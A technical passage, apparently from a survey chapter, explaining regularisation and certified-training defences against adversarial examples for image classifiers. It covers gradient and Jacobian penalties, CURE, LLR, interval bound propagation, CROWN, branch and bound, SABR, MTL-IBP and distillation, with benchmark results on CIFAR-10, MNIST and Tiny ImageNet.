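The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm, which means that ‖g‖_q is the largest value g·δ can take when δ has an ℓp length of one. The right-hand side approximates the worst-case loss that Mądry and colleagues minimise, and computing it requires no search.

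Suppose a network gives the correct class of a CIFAR-10 image a probability of 0.90, which is a loss of about 0.1. The prediction stays correct as long as the loss is below log 2, or 0.69. If each colour value can change by up to 8/255, the loss stays below this limit under the approximation when ‖g‖₁ is below about 19. This is an average gradient magnitude of 0.006 across the 3,072 colour values.

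In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved that under the usual random initialisation, the gradient norm ‖g‖₁ grows with the square root of the number of inputs, almost regardless of the architecture. When they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, the growth persisted after training and disappeared only under strong regularisation.

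They also showed that, to first order, training on the average of the clean loss and the loss after an FGSM step is the same as training on the penalised loss L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁. In their experiments on a small CIFAR-10 network, gradient penalties, single-step training and seven-step PGD training all gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. However, the attacks in that comparison moved each colour value by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3/255. A first-order approximation should work well at that distance, so the result is little evidence of how the methods compare at a budget six times larger.

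In the same experiments, gradients were also much larger on test images than on training images, and the gap widened during training. A penalty lowers the gradient only at the points where the optimiser evaluates it. The Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm anywhere in the input space (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*), so a small average gradient on the training set does not limit the gradient on new images. Hard limits on the constant, which a later section covers, avoid this problem.

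Many implementations penalise the square of the gradient norm. Finlay and Oberman derive this version by removing the fixed limit on the size of the perturbation δ. Instead, they subtract ‖δ‖²/(2c) from the increase in loss that the attacker tries to maximise. To first order, the best perturbation follows the steepest direction and has length c‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the dual norm of the gradient. Its net gain is (c/2)‖g‖², so c sets the strength of the penalty.

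### Double backpropagation and its shortcut

To lower the penalty by gradient descent, the optimiser needs to know how the input gradient changes with the weights. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun worked out a method in 1991, to improve accuracy on new data, and called it double backpropagation:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate to the input to obtain g, keeping a record of every operation.
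3. Add the penalty λ‖g‖² to the loss.
4. Backpropagate from this total to the weights, through the operations of both earlier passes.

The last step computes ∇_θ‖g‖² = 2(∂g/∂θ)ᵀg, which involves second derivatives. The software can compute this product without building the full matrix ∂g/∂θ, but it has to store the intermediate values of both passes, which takes memory and time on a large network.

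Finlay and Oberman avoid most of this by measuring the slope with a small step. Let d be the gradient scaled to length one. Then

‖g‖₂² ≈ ( (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h )²

for a small step size h. The software computes d with one ordinary backward pass and then treats it as a constant. A second ordinary pass gives the gradient of the right-hand side with respect to the weights. For ℓ∞ attacks, replacing d with sign(g)/√n, where n is the number of colour values, gives ‖g‖₁² up to a constant. On their CIFAR-10 networks this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

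The shortcut resembles an FGSM step, but with h = 0.01 and colour values from 0 to 1, it moves each value by only about 1/170 of what a budget of 8/255 would allow. Another benefit is that the penalty includes some of the curvature that an exact gradient would miss, because the shortcut measures the actual change in the loss over a short distance.

### Gradient penalties under attack

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, were the first to test the old gradient penalty thoroughly as a defence. They trained small convolutional networks on two datasets of digits and one of letters. For the penalty, they used double backpropagation with the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient. They then generated FGSM examples against each of four networks (undefended, distilled, adversarially trained and gradient-penalised) and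 tested every network on all four sets of examples.

The penalised networks were the most resistant to adversarial examples made for other networks, especially at large budgets. They seemed vulnerable to examples made for them, which also fooled all the other networks. This is partly because Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the penalty strength that did best on transferred examples. When they let stronger attacks run until the prediction changed, the altered digits often looked like the attacker's target digit. This suggests that the networks had learned something closer to human perception, but it doesn't show that they are robust within a fixed budget.

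Finlay and Oberman tested the penalty on harder images and against stronger attacks. They ran PGD and three other attacks, including one that needs no gradients, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each. Converted from error rates to accuracies, their ℓ∞ results were:

| Training | Clean | At 2/255 | At 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.1 |
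| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.2 |
| PGD training at 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.8 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.1 |

The penalty made the network much more robust, raising accuracy at 8/255 to 41%, compared with 1% for an undefended network. But the network adversarially trained for 8/255 was 12.7 points better still at that budget, so Finlay and Oberman are generous in calling the penalty competitive with adversarial training and putting the gap at about five points. PGD training at 2/255 beat the stronger penalty on all three accuracies, so the penalty's only advantage in this table is speed. They also trained penalised networks on ImageNet, and a later section compares those results with adversarial training.

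They supplemented these tests with a bound for each image. Let m(x) be the margin, the output for the correct class minus the highest other output. If the network's Lipschitz constant for m is K, no perturbation smaller than m(x)/K can change a correct prediction. This bound proved useless for ℓ∞ attacks, because K describes the steepest point anywhere. A tighter version uses the gradient at the image itself. The prediction is safe up to ε if

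m(x) ≥ ε‖∇m(x)‖_* + ω(ε),

where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm and ω(ε) is the largest error that a linear approximation makes within distance ε of any image. The inequality shows that a small gradient is not enough. A network can shrink its gradients by scaling down all its outputs, but its margins shrink by the same factor and nothing improves. And if ω(ε) is large, an image with a wide margin and a tiny gradient can still have an adversarial example nearby.

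The bounds are mathematically sound, but nobody can compute ω(ε) exactly for a realistic network. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling and fitting a statistical distribution to the largest errors. For the stronger penalty at 8/255, the resulting bound capped the error at 55.30%, but their attacks produced an error of 58.69%. The estimate must therefore have been wrong for some images, so the estimated bounds indicate robustness only roughly and do not certify it.

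### Penalising the logits instead of the loss

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss all but vanishes when a network is very confident of the correct class, however sensitive its logits are. It equals

∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y),

where p is the vector of class probabilities, y has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and J is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives ∂z_c/∂x_i of every logit with respect to every colour value. High confidence in the correct class brings p − y close to zero. A perturbation that shifts the logits far enough makes p − y large, and the loss then rises steeply.

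A Jacobian penalty removes the factor p − y and measures the sensitivity of the logits directly:

‖J‖_F² = Σ_c Σ_i (∂z_c/∂x_i)².

Penalising the Frobenius norm of J, the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the input, requires no labels and covers all classes. To first order, an image with logit margin m is at least m/(√2‖J‖_F) from the nearest decision boundary in ℓ2 distance, so reducing the norm while keeping the margin the same increases this minimum distance.

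The exact calculation takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes for an ImageNet network. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, replaced it with a random estimate based on the identity

‖J‖_F² = C · E[ ‖vᵀJ‖² ],

where C is the number of classes and v is a random direction in the space of logits, with length one. One v per image is enough, because the errors largely cancel over a batch of 100. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a small network on MNIST and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, had already used the same estimate to improve accuracy on clean images, and found that penalising the logits worked somewhat better than penalising the probabilities.

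On MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues' penalty cut the average Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1 and left clean accuracy at about 99%. The penalised network also withstood PGD better than one trained on FGSM examples. But this was a weak comparison, because the FGSM examples were perturbed by at most 0.01, while the PGD attack allowed changes of up to 32/255, or about 0.125. MNIST is also an easy test because its digits are nearly black and white.

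### Curvature regularisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured how adversarial training changes the curvature of a network's loss. They trained ordinary networks for a few more passes on attacked images, and the curvature around test images fell sharply.

Curvature here means the eigenvalues of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. A large positive eigenvalue means that the loss bends upwards quickly in some direction. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the prediction changes, g the gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue, which the theorem takes to be positive. If a quadratic approximation holds, the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation r* satisfies

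‖r*‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 ).

As ν approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches c/‖g‖, the distance given by the gradient alone. If c and ‖g‖ are both 1, that distance is 1, but a curvature of 4 reduces the bound to 0.5. So two images with the same loss and gradient can differ considerably in robustness, even though a gradient penalty would be the same for both.

Their regulariser, CURE, penalises the change in the gradient over a short step:

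L_CURE = L(x) + γ · ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖², with z = sign(∇L(x)) / ‖sign(∇L(x))‖₂.

The exact Hessian would have 3,072 × 3,072 entries, and most of its eigenvalues are small. CURE therefore measures curvature only along the direction FGSM would take, because the loss tends to bend most along its gradient. The finite step also matters for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The logits of such a network are piecewise linear, so a second derivative at a single point would miss the changes in slope at the kinks, which a finite step can cross.

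CURE takes two backward passes to compute, compared with about ten for a strong attack, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied it for only 20 passes through the data, starting from an ordinarily trained network. Penalties of this kind have less of a computational advantage on larger modern networks. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that explicit curvature penalties often made training about four times slower. They studied how stable a network's explanations are, not its accuracy under attack, but the slowdown is relevant to both.

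A WideResNet-28-10 trained with CURE scored 83.1% on clean images and 41.4% under twenty-step PGD at 8/255, against 87.3% and 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Running PGD for a hundred steps lowered CURE's score only to 41.1%, and an attack that used no gradients fooled the network less often than PGD, so gradient masking probably did not explain the result. AutoAttack later confirmed this for a smaller network, the ResNet-18 on RobustBench, which scores 83.11% on clean images and 38.50% under AutoAttack. The original paper reported 81.2% on clean images and 36.3% under PGD for its ResNet-18, so the RobustBench model probably came from a different training run.

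These results are compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, since a linear function is vulnerable only when its slope is steep. When curvature is low, the slope at the image is a good guide to the loss further away, so reducing that slope is worthwhile.

### Local linearity regularisation

CURE checks the curvature close to the image and in one direction. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, proposed checking the whole budget instead. Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) starts from the error that the linear approximation makes for a perturbation δ,

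e(δ; x) = | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x) |,

and takes the largest such error within the budget, γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of e(δ; x). Every perturbation in the budget then satisfies

| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ·∇L(x) | + γ(ε, x).

This is just the triangle inequality, but it turns the first-order approximation into a true bound by adding the error back. The training loss penalises both parts:

L_LLR = L(x) + λ·γ(ε, x) + μ·| δ*·∇L(x) |,

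where δ* is the perturbation with the largest linearisation error.

LLR searches for δ* by running several steps of PGD on e instead of on the loss. This finds the point where the loss departs most from a straight line, rather than the point where it is highest, but the procedure is otherwise the same as an attack. LLR therefore loses the main advantage of regularisers, which is that training needs no attack. PGD may also miss the true maximum, in which case the computed value of γ is too low for the bound to hold.

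What LLR offers in return is that a much weaker search will do. Qin and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network with one or two PGD steps, using either adversarial training or the γ penalty alone, and attacked the results with 200-step PGD aimed at every wrong class in turn, from 20 random starts:

| Training | Steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1 | 88.45% | 0.00% |
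| Adversarial | 2 | 76.63% | 0.00% |
| LLR | 1 | 93.03% | 1.60% |
| LLR | 2 | 90.46% | 44.50% |

With so few steps, adversarial training produced a jagged loss surface on which a short attack failed but a longer one succeeded. The γ penalty discourages such surfaces, though one step was still too few even with the penalty.

How much computation LLR saves depends on the task. On ImageNet at 4/255, two steps were enough, and training took 7 hours on 128 TPU cores, compared with 36 hours for 30-step adversarial training. LLR was also more accurate under attack, at 47.0% against 39.7% on 1,000 test images. For their best CIFAR-10 networks, however, Qin and colleagues used ten or fifteen steps, at least as many as adversarial training commonly uses.

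Their larger CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-40-8, scored 86.28% on clean images and 52.81% under their strongest attack. RobustBench later measured 52.84% under AutoAttack. Such close agreement is unusual for a 2019 defence and supports their argument that a nearly linear loss is easy to attack and therefore easy to evaluate accurately. The RobustBench score is almost nine points above the 44.04% of the original PGD-trained network and just below the 53.08% of TRADES.

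Part of LLR's lead over PGD training came from better training in general. Qin and colleagues retrained the other methods on the same architecture, with their own learning-rate schedule and with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. PGD training then reached 49.79%, TRADES 50.53% and CURE 45.51%. In this fairer comparison, LLR leads PGD training by three points, while CURE, which uses no search, trails PGD training by four. The gradient term also contributes, since removing it and keeping only γ lowered the score on a slightly smaller network from 51.13% to 49.38%.

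CURE and LLR did not use the synthetic training images that helped set more recent records, so their scores are best compared with those of other methods from 2018 and 2019.

### Weight decay, dropout, label smoothing and mixup

Most networks are already trained with a regulariser meant to improve accuracy on new images. Weight decay penalises the squared size of the weights. In a linear classifier this is the same as a Jacobian penalty, because the weights are the derivatives. In a deep network, weight decay controls sensitivity less directly, because sensitivity also depends on how the layers combine. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

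Hoffman and colleagues measured sensitivity on MNIST by the average Jacobian norm, which was 32.9 without regularisation, 21.5 with dropout, 4.6 with weight decay and 1.1 with the Jacobian penalty. Weight decay therefore reduces sensitivity substantially, at least in a small network. But it is far from enough as a defence on CIFAR-10. Standard training for WideResNets includes weight decay, and the resulting networks typically have 0% accuracy under a strong attack at 8/255.

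Label smoothing and mixup can make a network look much more robust than it is. Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images, with their labels averaged in the same proportion. Hongyi Zhang and others, who introduced it in 2017, found that it raised an ImageNet network's accuracy under white-box FGSM from about 9% to 25%, but that accuracy fell below 1% under an iterated version of the attack, with or without mixup. In 2020, Chaohao Fu and others reported that a WideResNet trained with label smoothing on CIFAR-10 kept as much as 75% accuracy under PGD, which would beat the current leaderboard record if it were genuine. The same network could not withstand perturbations transferred from an ordinary network, which points to gradient masking. This problem, covered in a later section, also explains why some regularisers designed as defences scored near zero when others retested them.

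These methods are more useful as additions to adversarial training. Tianyu Pang and others found in 2020 that a slightly different weight decay could lower an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by more than seven points, which is larger than the gain reported for many new defences. More regularisation isn't always better, however. Rice, Wong and Kolter tried weight penalties and mixup as remedies for robust overfitting, and found none of them on its own did significantly better than stopping training early.

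## Training for provable bounds on the output

Certified training computes a bound on the network's output that holds for every perturbation within the budget, and adjusts the weights to make the bound strong enough to prove that the label can't change. The penalties in the previous section make a network less sensitive, but they don't guarantee anything about a particular image.

The best argument for certified training is that a proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Without a proof, a stronger attack may always lower the measured accuracy. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten 8 and a perturbation budget of 0.1. After 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts, the network still classified the worst perturbation found as an 8, but an exhaustive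 search found a permitted perturbation that it classified as a 2.

On easy data, training for provable bounds lowers accuracy only slightly. In the MNIST experiments of Mao and colleagues, the best certified method at a budget of 0.1 proved 98.52% of the test images robust, while the same architecture with no defence classified 99.50% of clean images correctly. At a budget of 0.3, that method had higher accuracy under attack than PGD training (94.66% against 93.83%), although a newer form of adversarial training reached 95.02%.

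The methods below certify robustness in the ℓ∞ norm. Certificates for the ℓ2 norm mostly come from Lipschitz limits and randomised smoothing, which the next two sections cover.

### Interval bound propagation step by step

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it. At the input, each colour value gets an interval with its original value as the centre μ and the budget ε as the radius r. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, the new centres and radii are

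μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. In the first layer, r′ for a unit with weights w is ε‖w‖₁, the worst-case shift of the linear classifier in the first section.

A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of the interval:

[μ − r, μ + r] becomes [max(0, μ − r), max(0, μ + r)].

Consider a small network with inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and a budget of 1, which is large but keeps the numbers simple. Its hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its logit margin is h₁ − h₂ + 0.25. Without a perturbation the margin is 3 − 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, so the prediction is correct. IBP proceeds as follows:

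1. The input intervals are [1, 3] and [0, 2], with centres 2 and 1 and radius 1.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ has centre 3 and radius 2, which gives [1, 5]. The difference x₁ − x₂ has centre 1 and radius 2, which gives [−1, 3].
3. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies in [1, 5] and h₂ in [0, 3].
4. The smallest possible margin is therefore at least 1 − 3 + 0.25 = −1.75.

A positive lower bound would prove the prediction robust. The bound here is negative, so IBP can't rule out an attack, even though the true minimum is 0.25, which means no attack exists.

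### Where the looseness comes from

The simplest case of this problem is x − x. If x lies in [−1, 1], the difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic returns [−2, 2] because it treats the two occurrences of x as independent.

This is also why the bound fails in the example. The margin is −1.75 only if h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3. The first requires x₁ = 1 and the second requires x₁ = 3, so no single input can produce both.

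Errors of this kind build up from layer to layer. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) found that most linear and convolutional layers in its networks multiplied the average radius by 10 to 100. On an ordinary network of realistic depth, the final intervals are usually too wide to prove anything.

IBP is useful because training can change the network until the intervals are narrow. Gowal and colleagues build the worst set of logits that the bounds allow, ẑ, using the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. They then minimise

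L = κ · CE(z) + (1 − κ) · CE(ẑ),

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, z the logits for the clean image, and κ a weight that falls from 1 to 0.5 during training. If CE(ẑ) is below log 2, the image is provably robust. The budget starts at zero and grows slowly to its final size, because the loss is too hard to optimise if the intervals are wide from the start. Gowal and colleagues also bound the difference between two logits directly as a function of the last hidden layer. This avoids subtracting two intervals that depend on the same units.

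Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes, much less than a ten-step attack. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this simple method raised the best certified accuracy for a single network from 21.78% to 32.04%, overtaking methods with tighter bounds. Gowal and colleagues also certified 6.13% of a set of ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, at 1/255. That is low, but well above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

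### Linear relaxations

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and others introduced in 2018, reduces the x − x problem by keeping track of how each unit depends on the inputs. The only obstacle is the ReLU, which isn't linear. If its input a is always positive or always negative within the budget, the ReLU acts as a straight line and needs no approximation. If a can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the unit is unstable, and CROWN encloses the ReLU between two lines:

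αa ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

CROWN then works backwards from the margin. At each ReLU it substitutes the lower line where the unit raises the margin and the upper line where the unit reduces it. The result is a linear function of the inputs, whose minimum over the budget is computed as it is for a linear classifier.

In the example, h₁ is stable, because x₁ + x₂ is always positive. The other unit has l = −1 and u = 3, so h₂ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.75. Substituting this gives

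margin ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.75 + 0.25 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.5.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it equals −0.25. This is much better than IBP's −1.75, but still not enough for a proof.

### Exact answers and why they are hard

Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. The verifier picks an unstable ReLU and considers the inputs that switch it on separately from those that switch it off. Within each case that unit is exactly linear, so the bounds become tighter. If a case still has a negative lower bound, the verifier splits another unit. It continues until every case has a proof, an attack succeeds or time runs out.

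In the example, one split on h₂ is enough. When h₂ is on, the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 0.25 = 2x₂ + 0.25, which is at least 0.25. When h₂ is off, the margin is x₁ + x₂ + 0.25, which is at least 1.25. Both lower bounds are positive, so the prediction is robust.

The most widely used verifier of this kind, α,β-CROWN, improves the bounds by tuning the slopes α for each image by gradient descent and by using non-negative multipliers β to account for the condition that defines each case. In the second case above, the bound of 1.25 was computed without using the condition that x₁ − x₂ is at most zero. Under that condition, adding β(x₁ − x₂) to the margin can only lower it, so a lower bound on the sum is also valid for the margin. With β = 1, the sum is 2x₁ + 0.25, which is at least 2.25, the exact minimum for that case.

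A network with k unstable units may need up to 2ᵏ cases. Guy Katz and others proved in 2017 that exact verification is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is very unlikely to exist. A short construction shows why. Take a logical formula with n true-or-false variables and c clauses, each of which holds if at least one of its terms is true. Represent each variable by an input x_i between 0 and 1, and its negation by 1 − x_i. Then build a network that adds up two kinds of quantity:

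- for each clause, 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's terms
- for each variable, ReLU(2x_i − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x_i)

None of these quantities can exceed 1. A clause's quantity reaches 1 only if s is at least 1, and a variable's quantity reaches 1 only if x_i is exactly 0 or 1. The total can therefore reach n + c only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole formula. The allowed inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5, so a fast exact verifier would also solve logical satisfiability quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

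In practice, the time needed to verify an image depends on how many units are unstable, and certified training keeps that number small. Among Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, the IBP-trained one had only about 1% unstable units. If time runs out, the image counts as uncertified, so certified accuracy also depends on the verifier and its time limit.

### Between an underestimate and an overestimate

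The ideal training loss would be the worst loss within the budget. An attack finds a loss that is at most this large, and IBP computes one that is at least this large:

L_attack ≤ L_worst ≤ L_IBP.

Training on L_attack alone produces a network whose robustness can be proved for almost no inputs. Training on L_IBP lowers clean accuracy, because the interval bounds include outputs that no allowed perturbation can produce. The optimiser has to remove misclassifications among these outputs as well as among the attainable ones, and it can do so only by restricting the weights heavily.

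Training with tighter bounds has often given worse results than training with IBP. Nikola Jovanović and others attributed this in 2022 to losses that jump or react too sharply when the weights change. In CROWN, for example, a common rule sets the lower slope α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, so a tiny change in the weights can switch the slope and make the bound jump. IBP's bounds change continuously. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites this result alongside theorems on the limits of interval analysis, which a later section discusses.

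CROWN-IBP, from 2020, is a compromise between IBP and CROWN that uses fast IBP bounds for the hidden layers and a single backward CROWN pass for the output. The original version moves gradually from these bounds to pure IBP during training.

More recent methods give up the requirement that the training loss be a true upper bound, and leave the proof to a verifier afterwards. SABR, the method that Müller and colleagues introduced, applies IBP to a small box around an attacked point:

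1. Run PGD to find a perturbed image with a high loss.
2. Choose a box radius λε, where λ is between 0 and 1.
3. Centre the box on the attacked image, shifting it if necessary so that it stays within the budget.
4. Propagate the box with IBP and train on the resulting loss.

A small box around a successful attack should contain most of the harmful inputs while accumulating much less error than a larger one. Müller and colleagues proved that when a ReLU receives negative inputs more often than positive ones, as in their trained networks, its average output radius grows more than proportionally with the input radius. Halving the input radius therefore more than halves the average output radius.

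MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and others introduced, simply takes a weighted sum:

L = (1 − λ) · L_attack + λ · L_IBP.

In both methods, λ = 0 is adversarial training and λ = 1 is IBP. The best value depends strongly on the perturbation budget. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used λ = 0.004 for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and λ = 0.5 at 8/255. Even with λ = 0.004, the MTL-IBP network had a certified accuracy of about 63% at 2/255, whereas an adversarially trained network with the same architecture reached only 1.2% on the first 500 test images.

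### A controlled comparison

Researchers had usually compared a new method with published scores for older ones, even when the training schedules and verifiers differed. Mao and colleagues retrained and tuned the main methods on one seven-layer network and used the same verifier for all of them. They also fixed errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using averages over each batch. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent.

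| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 / ≈0 | 78.71 / ≈0 | 46.78 / ≈0 |
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

The figures of about zero for PGD training rest on only ten images per benchmark.

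Mixing in an attack clearly helps at the small budgets. MTL-IBP beats IBP by at least 7.9 points on both clean and certified accuracy at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet. At 8/255, its clean accuracy is nearly six points higher, but its certified accuracy is only 0.13 points higher. Equal tuning also shrank some published advantages. On MNIST at 0.3, the relative gap in certified error between IBP and the best newer method, which had the lower error, fell from about 8% to about 2.5%.

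The methods also tend to fail on the same images. At that MNIST budget, none of six certified methods could prove robustness for 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the methods failed independently, there would be almost no such images. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically harder. All six methods rely on IBP, so the shared failures could also reflect a limit of interval bounds.

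### Comparing whole Pareto fronts

Each of these methods can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a comparison of single networks depends on which trade-off each researcher chose. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) instead compared Pareto fronts, the sets of networks for which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. An automatic search, guided by a fast, incomplete verifier, tried 300 configurations of each method on each benchmark. They then ran α,β-CROWN on a selection of the best networks.

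Older methods had been badly undertuned. With better tuning, CROWN-IBP reached 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, about nine and four points above the scores of Mao and colleagues. Part of the improvement came from giving the clean loss substantial weight early in training, a practice of Gowal and colleagues that later researchers had dropped. Tuning also helped newer methods. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR rose from 30.58% clean and 20.96% certified accuracy to 40.61% and 28.86%, a larger gain than most new methods report.

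At the smaller budgets, SABR was generally best for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods contributed to the combined front, including plain IBP, which reached 50.98% clean and 35.35% certified accuracy. Certified accuracy at this budget has barely risen since the 2018 IBP paper, which reported 32.04%. It reached 34.97% in 2021, after Zhouxing Shi and others improved how IBP networks are initialised and regularised, and 35.84% in 2026 for the best network with standard ReLUs.

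Some of the published scores are also too high because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning. The resulting fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Test-set tuning is the obvious explanation, although having fewer images to train on may account for part of the drop.

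Scores also varied by chance between training runs, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points, so Kaulen and colleagues disregard smaller differences. Many of the published improvements at 8/255 are smaller than this. Longer verification is unlikely to settle such close comparisons. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the front unchanged and reduced the verification time for the SABR networks at 2/255 from 1,585 to 227 hours.

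### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 are meant to recover some of the accuracy lost in certified training. Both use distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher is adversarially trained, and the student also trains on IBP bounds so that a verifier can certify it.

AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack part of MTL-IBP with a comparison of predictions:

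L = (1 − λ) · KL( p_teacher(x) ‖ p_student(x + δ) ) + λ · L_IBP.

The student is trained to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. With ordinary labels, a larger margin always lowers the cross-entropy loss, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, the loss is lowest when the student's logits for those classes differ by log 7, or about 1.9. Melis and colleagues argue that this makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP.

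CC-Dist, from De Palma, instead compares features, the values just before the network's last layer. For each feature, it moves the student's value for the attacked image part of the way towards IBP's lower bound and, separately, towards its upper bound. It then penalises the result that is further from the teacher's value for the clean image. De Palma added this penalty to CC-IBP, which is similar to MTL-IBP but mixes the logits instead of the losses.

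De Palma trained networks on CIFAR-10 using CC-IBP with and without the teacher, six times each. At 2/255, the teacher raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one percentage point, while the change in certified accuracy was within the margin of error. The teacher has to be robust, because with an ordinarily trained one, certified accuracy at 2/255 was 62.52%, lower than with no teacher. Training the teacher added about 37 minutes to a run of four and a half hours, but the estimated time to verify the finished network rose from 20 to 30 hours.

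The two papers reach different conclusions about what the student should imitate. De Palma found that matching features worked better than matching logits, by about one point on both accuracies at 2/255. Using the same teacher and training code for both methods, Melis and colleagues found that AD-CERT certified 65.20% of images at 2/255 and CC-Dist 59.80%. Neither comparison is decisive. De Palma's logit version applied the teacher's target to logits already mixed with IBP bounds, which AD-CERT avoids. Melis and colleagues' score for CC-Dist is almost five points below De Palma's own, so the teacher or the settings probably didn't suit CC-Dist.

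The table compares the two methods' main published results with those of networks from the Pareto-front study, to help assess how much either method adds to a well-tuned network with no teacher. Clean accuracy is again listed first.

| Training | Teacher | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | yes | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
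| CC-Dist | yes | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | no | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| SABR, retuned | no | 81.96 / 64.11 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |

On CIFAR-10, careful tuning nearly matches distillation. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP without a teacher has about 2.5 points higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT and almost the same clean accuracy, while CC-Dist has the highest clean accuracy. De Palma's repeated runs suggest that a teacher helps when other settings are equal, but nobody has yet tuned the distillation methods as thoroughly as Kaulen and colleagues tuned the others.

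SortNet, a 2022 design whose architecture limits how fast the output can change, has the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ahead of all these networks. Its certified accuracy is 40.39% and its clean accuracy is 54.84%.

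## Limiting how fast the output can change

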